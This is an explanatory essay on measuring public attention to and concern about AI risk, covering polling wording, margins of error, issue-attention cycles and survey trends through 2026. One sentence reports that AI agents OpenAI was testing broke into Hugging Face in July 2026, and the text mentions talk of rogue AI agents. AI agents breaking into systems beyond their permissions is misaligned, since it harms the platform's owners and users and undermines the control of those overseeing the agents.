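# How public attention to AI risk changes over time, and whether deliberation can track it

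## What public attention to AI risk is and how it is measured

Public attention to AI risk is the notice that people, news media and politicians give to the harms artificial intelligence might cause. Those harms range from lost jobs and fraud to the possibility that very capable systems escape human control and endanger humanity. Pollsters asked the public some questions about AI before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have asked far more since. Political scientists developed most of the pollsters' methods before chatbots existed, to study inflation, war and the environment, and the same difficulties arise when pollsters apply them to AI.

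Four terms are easy to confuse. Attention is how much people, news media or politicians notice and talk about an issue at a given time. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, whether or not they were already thinking about the issue. Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text or speaker emphasizes. For example, one article might present a new AI model as an economic opportunity, while another presents it as a danger.

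A person may sincerely tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and still vote on the price of groceries. This combination of high concern and low salience is common. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that high. The headline's "don't care" overstates this result, since people can still care about an issue outside their top two. Voters also prioritized other issues in the November midterms, when the AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 people, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy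 are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for everything else.

Scholars do not all use these words the same way. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, for instance, distinguishes "contextual" salience, the attention an issue gets from important political actors, from "individual" salience, its importance to a particular person. Below, "attention" means contextual salience.

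### News counts and search data

The simplest measure of attention is a count of news stories. Researchers search an archive for a term such as "artificial intelligence" and add up the articles for each week or month. The count measures how much editors published, but not who read the articles or whether any reader worried. It also depends heavily on the search term. Searching for "AI" alone returns product reviews and stories about share prices, while searching for "AI" together with "extinction" leaves out most stories about jobs. To study frames, researchers also have to sort each article by the aspect it emphasizes most, and two careful readers can disagree about which aspect that is.

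Search data reflect public interest more directly, because people type the queries themselves. Google Trends, the usual source, reports relative interest, scaled so that the peak in the chosen period equals 100. It doesn't show how many people searched, or whether they were afraid or just curious. A search for "ChatGPT" counts the same whether it comes from a frightened parent or a student who wants help with an essay. Both measures are cheap and fast, and both cover periods with no polls on the subject.

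### The "most important problem" question

The standard measure of salience is a question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. For Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,200 American adults in July 2026. The most common answer was the government and poor leadership, at 28%, while 11% named the cost of living. Under 1% gave answers in the category "advancement of computers/technology", which had not risen above 1% in any month since January.

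The public may see AI as more of a national problem than those very low figures suggest. Survey answers are sorted into categories, so someone who says "AI is taking our jobs" might well be counted under unemployment. Free answers also spread across many issues, so even a leading issue can have a low share. In the surveys behind WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents mentioned "inflation", the most frequent term.

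The deeper trouble is that the question mixes two things. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue from the degree to which it is a problem, meaning the gap between what a person wants and what the person is getting. An "important problem" is the product of the two:

important problem = importance × size of the gap

The most important problem is the issue with the largest product of weight and gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives AI a weight of 0.3 and prices a weight of 0.2, and sees a gap of 2 on AI and 4 on prices. AI scores 0.6 and prices score 0.8, so she names prices, although AI matters more to her. If inflation then eases and the gap on prices falls to 2, prices score 0.4 and she names AI, even though neither AI nor her view of it has changed.

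Wlezien tested part of this on Gallup's data and found that Americans named economic problems more often when economic indicators worsened. The share can change sharply within a month. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, the share naming an economic problem rose from 28% in July 2026 to 38% in August, then fell to 31% in September. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly improves the measure. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found the two sets of answers "strikingly similar" and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

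The question is also limited to problems facing this country today, which suits AI risk poorly because the danger is global and mostly in the future. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) showed how much these limits can affect whether people name the environment. In September 2009, researchers randomly assigned Americans to one of four wordings and recorded the first problem each person mentioned.

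| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 222 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 237 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 211 |
| Most serious future problem for the world, supposing nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% | 236 |

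A telephone survey that November found nearly the same difference between the first and last wordings, with 2% of respondents naming the environment under the first and 21% under the last. AI risk resembles climate change in the relevant respects, so Gallup's figure of under 1% probably understates how many people would name AI as a future threat to the world. The figure is still a fair measure of what Americans want dealt with now, which politicians have reason to care about.

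American answers are also a little unusual internationally. Gallup put a similar question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries in 2025, and only eight countries besides the United States ranked politics first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The problems people name instead of AI may therefore differ between the United States and other countries.

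### Closed questions and the middle answer

Pollsters usually measure concern with closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, and the answers offered affect the results. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. 55% said harm, 34% said good and 11% had no opinion. In May, Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, also offered a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good. 52% chose it, while 39% chose harm and 9% chose good.

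Careful surveys have found both that a third of Americans are optimistic about AI and that fewer than one in ten are. Question wording may explain part of the difference, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about AI's effects more generally. Still, other surveys fit the pattern. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American polls and noted that 37% took the middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five polls. Offering a middle answer therefore changes how lopsided opinion looks, but negative views remain more common.

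The strength of the wording also affects the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be right, but the 73% includes the 35% who were only "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. The Argument's voters had to call extinction likely, and 27% did, but neitherQuinnipiac's figure nor this one is the true level of fear about AI.

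People who say they are worried about AI may have different risks in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents, systems that act on their own. A headline about "AI risk" can cover both concerns without distinguishing between them.

### Who is in the sample

For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from the population. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers. The other four pollsters in Roser's comparison use online panels whose members they recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. By contrast, anyone can join an opt-in panel. Roser left out polls that use such panels, citing a case in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, while 3% did when Pew asked its own randomly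 recruited panel the same question.

Opt-in samples can still show how question wording changes answers. Yeager and colleagues ran their wording experiment a third time on an opt-in sample, with 3,486 people out of 164,091 invited, and mentions of the environment again rose from 1% to 21%. The comparison was sound, even though the sample was not random, because people were randomly assigned to different wordings. Random assignment does not make an opt-in panel reliable for estimating the level of concern in a whole country.

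### The margin of error, and when a change is real

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by some amount. If a pollster ran the same survey 100 times with a margin of error of 3 points at the usual 95% level, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure (Pew Research Center, *5 key things to know about the margin of error*). For a share p in a sample of n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

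Claims that concern is rising or fading need something else, the margin for a difference between two polls. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula. If independent polls of n₁ and n₂ people find shares p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE(p₂ − p₁) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

and the margin of error is 1.96 times that. When the two polls have equal margins, the margin for the change is about 1.41 times as large as either.

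In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 people Quinnipiac polled expected AI to do more harm than good. In September, 53% of 1,202 people did, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The difference between the two polls has a standard error of 1.96 points and a margin of error of about 3.8. The 2-point fall is well within that margin, so it doesn't show that Americans became less worried over the summer.

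Weighting makes the real margin larger still. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. This reduces bias but raises the variance of the result by a factor called the design effect. Dividing each n in the formula by that poll's design effect accounts for this. In an example from Langer Research's online calculator, *MoE Machine*, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 are only as precise as 667 unweighted ones, and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. With the same design effect, the margin on Quinnipiac's change would be about 4.7 points.

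Some changes are well beyond the margin of error. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share who see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,270 respondents, and if the 2025 survey was of similar size, the margin of error for the change is a little over 2 points before weighting. But the share was 40% in 2023, so a comparison starting that year shows no rise. Pew advises trusting a series of polls over any pair.

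The margin of error covers only sampling error. Question wording and people not answering the phone add further errors. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* summarises a study of 4,221 late-campaign election polls, which put the actual margin at 6 to 7 points, about double what pollsters usually state. Election polls can be checked against the election result, but there is no equivalent check for polls about fear of AI.

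### Deliberation and the meanings of "tracking"

All these instruments record what people say, search for or read in the ordinary course of life. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after participants study and discuss an issue. It measures considered opinion, which is what people think after information and discussion. A citizens' assembly, a group that organisers choose by lottery to match the population, also writes recommendations. Neither can measure attention, since the organisers create it by inviting participants to spend hours on AI. Sample sizes also limit how small a change in opinion they can detect. If two deliberations a year apart each had 300 new participants, an opinion near 50% would have to move by about 8 points before anyone could rule out chance.

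Whether deliberation can "track" public concern depends on which of three meanings is intended. Tracking could mean following the public's mood, in which case a deliberative poll should rise and fall with ordinary polls, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay for one. It could mean following what people would think if they were informed. Or it could mean keeping pace with the technology, in which case a panel that studied chatbots in 2023 is out of date once AI agents arrive, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Below, tracking has the second meaning unless the text states otherwise. It requires repeated measurements of considered opinion to register real changes in public concern soon enough for someone to use the results. These measurements can differ from the public's mood. For example, a frightening but misleading news story might alarm the public, but it should not change the results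 of a good deliberative measure.

### From ChatGPT to December 2026

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November. A later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit", and the American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke there about opportunity rather than safety. The dangers of AI returned to the news in 2026. In mid-September, after warnings from industry figures, about two-thirds of Americans in one poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac's 73% figure followed on 30 September,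 amid talk of "rogue AI agents". When Americans voted on 3 November, the economy was their top issue. At the start of December 2026, concern was widespread but salience was still low on the measures above.

People who study this record disagree about how public attention to AI risk will change. Some expect it to fade as the news moves on, and the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that this happens with most public problems. Others think concern about AI is now established and will last regardless of the news. A third view is that leaders and news media shift the public's focus between AI's benefits and its safety. Supporters of deliberation believe that citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls can show what an informed public would want as events unfold. Critics reply that a few hundred people, meeting once, cannot represent a public that keeps changing.

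## The case that attention to AI risk fades with the news

Around 1970 American interest in the environment surged, much faster than the environment itself changed. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long that interest would last, and his answer is the basis of the case that attention to AI risk will fade. Most major domestic problems, he argued, go through a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed and then bored, usually before anyone has solved the problem. The cycle has five stages:

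1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event frightens the public, which also believes that leaders can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. People then realize the cost. A real solution would take a lot of money and sacrifice, partly because the arrangements behind the problem benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
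4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a threatening subject and others get bored, while a newer problem usually enters its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Programs that governments set up in the second stage usually survive.

AI's recent history fits these stages fairly well. Some researchers worried about advanced AI long before 2022. The extinction warning and the British safety summit of 2023 look like alarmed discovery, and the turn toward opportunity at the Paris summit of 2025 looks like declining interest. But Downs let the stages vary in length, so almost any history can be made to fit. A supporter can call lasting attention a long second stage, or call a return of attention, like the one in September 2026, a revival in the fifth. His conditions for a problem to go through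 the cycle are easier to check.

### Downs's three conditions applied to AI

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people suffered from it much less than some minority did. The minority was usually under 15% of the population, too few to keep everyone else's attention on the problem. AI seems to meet this condition for now. Extinction hasn't happened, and fraud or job loss directly affects some people much more than others. Data centers may be an exception. The day before the November midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. People who live near a construction site have a lasting reminder of the issue, unlike people who read an article about extinction. If job losses became widespread, AI would no longer meet Downs's condition.

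AI easily meets the second condition, that the arrangements causing the harm also provide significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. According to Google Trends, Americans' most common searches with the phrase "best AI for" are about coding, writing and math. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, found that 45.2% of 2025 reports mentioned adopting AI. Slowing AI down would therefore take benefits away from many people, as Downs's third stage requires.

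Finally, the problem must have no intrinsically exciting qualities, or must have lost them. Downs's example was the riots of the 1960s, which held the public's attention while television showed them every night. This is the condition AI may not meet, because it keeps producing new incidents. The OECD's monthly count of AI incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Stanford University figures reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A supporter of Downs could reply that incidents this frequent are routine, and that people stop noticing them. That seems right for chatbot errors and faked videos, but it is less convincing for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before, which more capable systems may well produce.

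### Competition for limited room

An issue might lose attention because other issues displace it, not only because people get bored. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public attention is scarce, and that problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media and political institutions. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Unless that capacity grows, one issue's rise pushes another out, and an issue needs continuing drama to keep its place. A few problems become what they called "celebrities", while most get little notice.

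This is a second, and probably better, explanation for why attention would fade. In Downs's account people tire of AI risk, whereas in Hilgartner and Bosk's they can remain just as interested and still hear less about it because a war has started. Other issues were competing for American voters' attention in 2026. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters in April to name the most important issue in their own words, 29% named the economy and a combined 25% named Iran, foreign policy or war, which had been the top concern for several weeks before. No party has made AI its own issue either. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on policies to deal with AI.

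Hilgartner and Bosk also expected competition to produce successive waves of definitions of the same problem. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) shows something like this for AI. It sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes take a growing share of coverage, some take a shrinking share, and others come and go, so one AI danger can fade from the news while another replaces it.

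### News counts and searches since 2022

News coverage of AI remained heavy after the excitement over ChatGPT. The European Commission's research service (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream online articles about generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, which covers 141,509 articles from the two years after the launch, describes a move from novelty to "stabilized, institutional attention". So if attention to AI risk has faded, it has faded while news about AI in general remained plentiful and steady.

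The most useful monthly data come from *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026). The study collected 1,116,091 online articles about generative AI and its governance, and scored how much each month's coverage emphasized risk and safety. The table gives the highest-scoring month of each year and a simple average of the monthly scores.

| Year | Average score | Highest month | Score that month | Score a month later |
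|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.57 | October | 1.63 | 1.04 |
| 2024 | 0.67 | January | 1.52 | 0.68 |
| 2025 | 0.38 | June | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 2026, to June | 0.32 | March | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The best evidence that attention to AI risk fades with the news is that each year's peak in attention was lower than the last, and attention fell by 27% to 70% within a month of each peak. Average attention in early 2026 was about half its 2024 level. News coverage of other dramatic events also fades. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (2026), which followed events for up to 30 days, found that the number of stories surged rapidly and then gradually declined.

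There are three problems with reading the table as a simple record of fading alarm. The scores measure emphasis, so they could have fallen because other AI news grew while the number of stories about risk held steady. The scores peaked in October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the method looks for words about safety, so the peak may partly reflect the summit's name. The data end in June 2026, before that September's warnings.

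Recorded AI incidents have risen in number but not as a share of AI news. The AI Incident Database, which records harms from AI systems, listed 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security. According to a note on the OECD's incident monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's data, describes the share as stable. Either way, a regular reader probably sees more stories about AI going wrong than two years ago, and even more stories about AI in general. If room in the news is limited, as Hilgartner and Bosk argued, the share is a better measure than the count of how well AI risk competes for that room.

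Search data show no decline in interest in AI itself. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's assistant Gemini was the top trending search worldwide in 2025 and that the Chinese model DeepSeek was sixth. Lilach Bullock (2026), a marketing consultant, found that American searches for 30 AI terms grew 33.5% in a year, though she chose terms that suggest a person is ready to act. These are mostly searches for products. They fit Downs's second condition but don't show whether searches about AI's dangers rose or fell.

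Company reports are harder to reconcile with the idea that attention fades. *The AI Risk Observatory* found that 9.8% of annual reports mentioned AI as a risk in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025, and partial figures for 2026 suggest a further rise. In 2025, companies were writing more about AI risk while AI governance news emphasized it less. Part of this difference is delay, since an annual report describes the previous year, and part is what Downs expected of institutions, which keep working on a problem after the public has moved on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested his theory on American government organizations, likewise found that their activity peaked when public concern was greatest or just after.

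### Where voters ranked AI in 2026

Americans polled before the midterms ranked familiar issues highest. In May, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reported a Pew survey that asked 5,103 adults whether each item on a list was "a very big problem for the country today". Economic issues dominated. In October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that inflation, the most important issue for four years, had become more important still. On 29 October, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities. Two days later, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reported the same order, with 50% of registered voters calling the economy "extremely important" and 50% saying the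 same of health care.

In February, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote: "the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change". AI was not an option, so the poll couldn't show that it mattered to voters. But AI ranked low even in polls that included it. EconoTimes reported that a survey by the Associated Press and the research group NORC put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The Argument's poll found that few voters put it among their top two issues.

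Few senior congressional staff seem to expect AI to be among voters' top concerns. In April, staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) predicted which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living appeared in 93% of their answers, and AI or data centers in 6%.

These rankings support the argument about competition more than the argument about fading. An issue can fade only if it was once prominent, and nothing in the 2026 polls suggests that AI was ever near the top of voters' lists. The emphasis on risk in the news did rise and fall.

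### Genetically modified food, nuclear power and the environment

News coverage of genetically modified (GM) food peaked at a low level. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, found 767 articles about plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. Coverage rose to 31 articles in 1987, then fell below 20 a year for most of the 1990s, even as regulators approved the first products and the industry grew quickly. Coverage peaked in 2000, after campaigners found StarLink, a GM corn approved only for animal feed, in Taco Bell taco shells, and food companies recalled millions of boxes. Even then, a raw count for the year came to only 155 articles, compared with 774 about Elian Gonzalez, a six-year-old Cuban boy at the center of a custody fight, and more than 1,000 about the presidential election. In polls,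 public concern about GM food stayed minimal.

Nisbet and Huge attribute much of this to where officials made the decisions. A 1986 federal framework left GM crops to regulatory agencies, where scientists and companies argued over technical details, and newspapers mostly gave the story to business and science reporters. Coverage of AI risk could decline similarly if governments hand the subject to auditors and technical agencies. But the comparison is limited because people generally know when they are using a chatbot, while few Americans knew when they were eating GM corn. The American case was also unusually calm, and Nisbet and Huge note that GM crops caused more controversy elsewhere.

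Nuclear power, by contrast, still got a good deal of coverage decades after the public discovered it. In 2000 the same two newspapers ran 403 articles mentioning nuclear energy, more than twice as many as on plant biotechnology and well above the 234 on climate change. Nuclear power also began with a favorable image and friendly regulators, but its opponents redefined it as dangerous and moved the decisions into open politics.

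Downs wrote that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than problems the public has yet to discover. His own example, the environment, fits this. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* found that pollution had largely disappeared from Americans' open answers about the biggest problems, while support for protecting the environment was no "flash in the pan". The AI figures follow the same pattern so far. Couaran and colleagues' score for risk was 0.16 in November 2022 and averaged 0.32 in the first half of 2026, twice its starting level even after the decline. A defensible version of the view therefore predicts that attention will fall from its peaks but stay above the very low level of 2021.

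### What the view predicts for 2027

If the view is right, most of the attention that AI risk received in September 2026 should be gone by early 2027 unless new events renew it. On Couaran and colleagues' scale, the 2027 average should be well below 2024's 0.67 but still above 0.16. The share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem should stay around 1%. New accidents should produce short peaks, which should also be lower than earlier ones if the pattern since 2023 holds. Companies should keep listing AI as a risk even as attention fades. Rising peaks would count against the view, as would a steady climb in AI's rank during months with little AI news.

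Downs's account and Hilgartner and Bosk's predict different outcomes if inflation eased or the war with Iran left the headlines. The extra room in the news might bring the public back to AI if other issues had only distracted it, as Hilgartner and Bosk's account implies, but would not be enough if people had grown bored with the subject, as Downs's implies.

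## The case that concern about AI is lasting

News about AI governance emphasized risk about half as much in early 2026 as in 2024, yet Americans stayed just as worried about AI. This is the best reason to think that concern will last. Downs's cycle describes attention, which depends on new stories, while concern is an opinion that people can hold without them. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI was more worrying than exciting can go on thinking so for years without reading another article. People who expect concern to last can therefore accept that attention fades, but they argue that much of the public has already made up its mind, and that work and daily life now give people reasons to stay worried.

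Testing whether concern about AI lasts requires questions that pollsters have repeated over several years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that such questions are rare for AI because most surveys cover only one point in time.

### A step in 2023, then a plateau

Pew has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives every result from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The last column shows what the "more concerned" share would have been if it had risen at a constant rate from the first survey to the last.

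| Survey dates | More concerned | More excited | Equally both | Concern on a steady climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% | 41% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% | 49% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Almost the whole rise in concern came in the seven and a half months after December 2022. A steady climb would have put concern 9 points lower than it was in the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center reported at the time that concern outweighed excitement in every major demographic group. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the others were about as precise, the margin of error for a change between two surveys is roughly 2.5 points. No two surveys since 2023 differ by more than 2 points, so the differences could be sampling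 error. Roser correctly notes that worried Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, but the ratio had already passed five to one by 2023.

Pew changed the wording after the first survey. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. The new wording can't explain the jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, because Pew used it both times. But the switch might have hidden a smaller change between 2021 and December 2022.

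Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June 2026, a few weeks before AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Any alarm that the July incidents caused could not have affected the 52% figure, so it is better evidence of lasting concern than a poll from that September would be.

Pew's national figures suggest that concern about AI jumped once and then stayed level for three years. This pattern suggests that people discovered what chatbots could do, formed a view and kept it. A steady climb would instead suggest that something keeps adding to people's worry, and that the share who are concerned will be higher still in 2028. The three flat years are good evidence that concern doesn't fade quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about the next ten years, and they give no reason to expect growth.

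In March 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans on its opt-in panel to select all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". When YouGov (2026) repeated the question about a year later, both figures were the same, but the share choosing "skeptical" had fallen from 44% to 38%.

In the Bentley-Gallup series, the share saying AI does "more harm than good" had fallen by 2025 and then returned to about its 2023 level, so the series doesn't show a plateau. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) says attitudes were improving in the two years before 2026. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup asks about effects, so people may have come to judge AI's effects less harshly while remaining uneasy about it. Still, anyone looking only at Gallup's figures in 2025 would reasonably have concluded that concern was fading.

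### Young adults and fear for jobs

Pew's flat national figure conceals large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
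| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Even with only 500 people per age group in each survey, the margin of error for a change would be about 7 points, so the rise among young adults looks real. Gallup also found a rise among adults under 30, with the share seeing more harm than good going from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern rose sharply and then lost about two-thirds of the gain, which fits better with the view that concern fades.

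Pew's question may hide a further change, because it records whether concern outweighs excitement but not by how much. A person who goes from mild unease to serious fear gives the same answer both times. Concern about jobs has risen while answers to the general question stayed flat. The largest increase was in the share of people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported a rise in workers' fear for their own jobs.

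| What people said | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| AI will decrease job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers worried that technology will make their own job obsolete (Saad) | 20% (2025) | 27% (August 2026) |

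The last of these questions has the longest history. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share of worried workers was between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021 and reached 22% in August 2023. It was slightly lower in 2025, before the seven-point rise. If about 600 workers answered each year, the margin of error for a change would be about 5 points before weighting, so the rise since 2025 is probably real, while the 5-point rise since 2023 is borderline. Gallup did the 2026 interviews after the July incidents, unlike the other three surveys in the table, so some of the increase may be a reaction to that summer's news.

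### Britain and the more optimistic countries

The 2023 jump also occurred outside the United States. Ipsos (2023) found that 52% of people across 31 countries were nervous about products and services that use AI, up 13 points in 18 months. The survey had added countries, which can shift the average, but Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* reports a 12-point rise in the 24 countries that both surveys covered. In 2026 the average for 32 countries was 50%. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) concludes that attitudes have changed little since the jump, which it links to ChatGPT.

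The same survey found that 51% were excited about such products, slightly more than were nervous, and that many were both. Pew makes respondents weigh concern against excitement, while Ipsos measures the two separately, so the Ipsos figures can't show whether nervousness outweighs excitement for any one person. Attitudes vary widely by region. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely than others to be excited about AI and to think its benefits exceed its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos data from 30 countries, notes that belief in AI's benefits grew in many of them between 2022 and 2025. On average, nervousness has lasted worldwide, but worry clearly outweighs enthusiasm mainly in the richer English-speaking countries.

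Britain is one of the more worried countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 62% of Britons were nervous about AI products and 29% were excited, the latter down 8 points from a year earlier. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. With about 1,000 respondents each time, the margin of error for that change would be a little over 4 points. British opinion therefore seems to have kept getting more negative after 2023, when the American national figure stopped moving.

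YouGov has asked Britons about automation for years. In 2023, YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* reported that 64% expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, while 7% expected the opposite. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. YouGov also asks British workers twice a year how worried they are that their type of work could be automated within their lifetime. YouGov's *How much Brits worry about the automation of their work* gives samples of 914 to 1,133 workers, so a change of less than 4 or 5 points between waves doesn't mean much. The question doesn't mention any product or event, so answers should be less sensitive to the latest headline than answers about a particular chatbot.

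### What might keep people worried

The best-supported explanation is that AI threatens people's jobs. Fear of one's job becoming obsolete rose between 2021 and 2023, and Gallup found almost all of the increase among workers with college degrees. Their figure rose from 8% to 20%, while the figure for other workers stayed near 24%. This is consistent with people reacting to what the technology can do, since ChatGPT can write text and code but can't do physical work. General gloom about the economy is an unlikely cause, because this was the only one of the six work-related worries Gallup tracks that grew significantly over those two years.

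The economy is harder to rule out as a cause of public concern in 2026. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points from a year before, and that one in three thought AI could put their own job at risk. But the labor market was also slowing, so some of this worry might disappear in a recovery.

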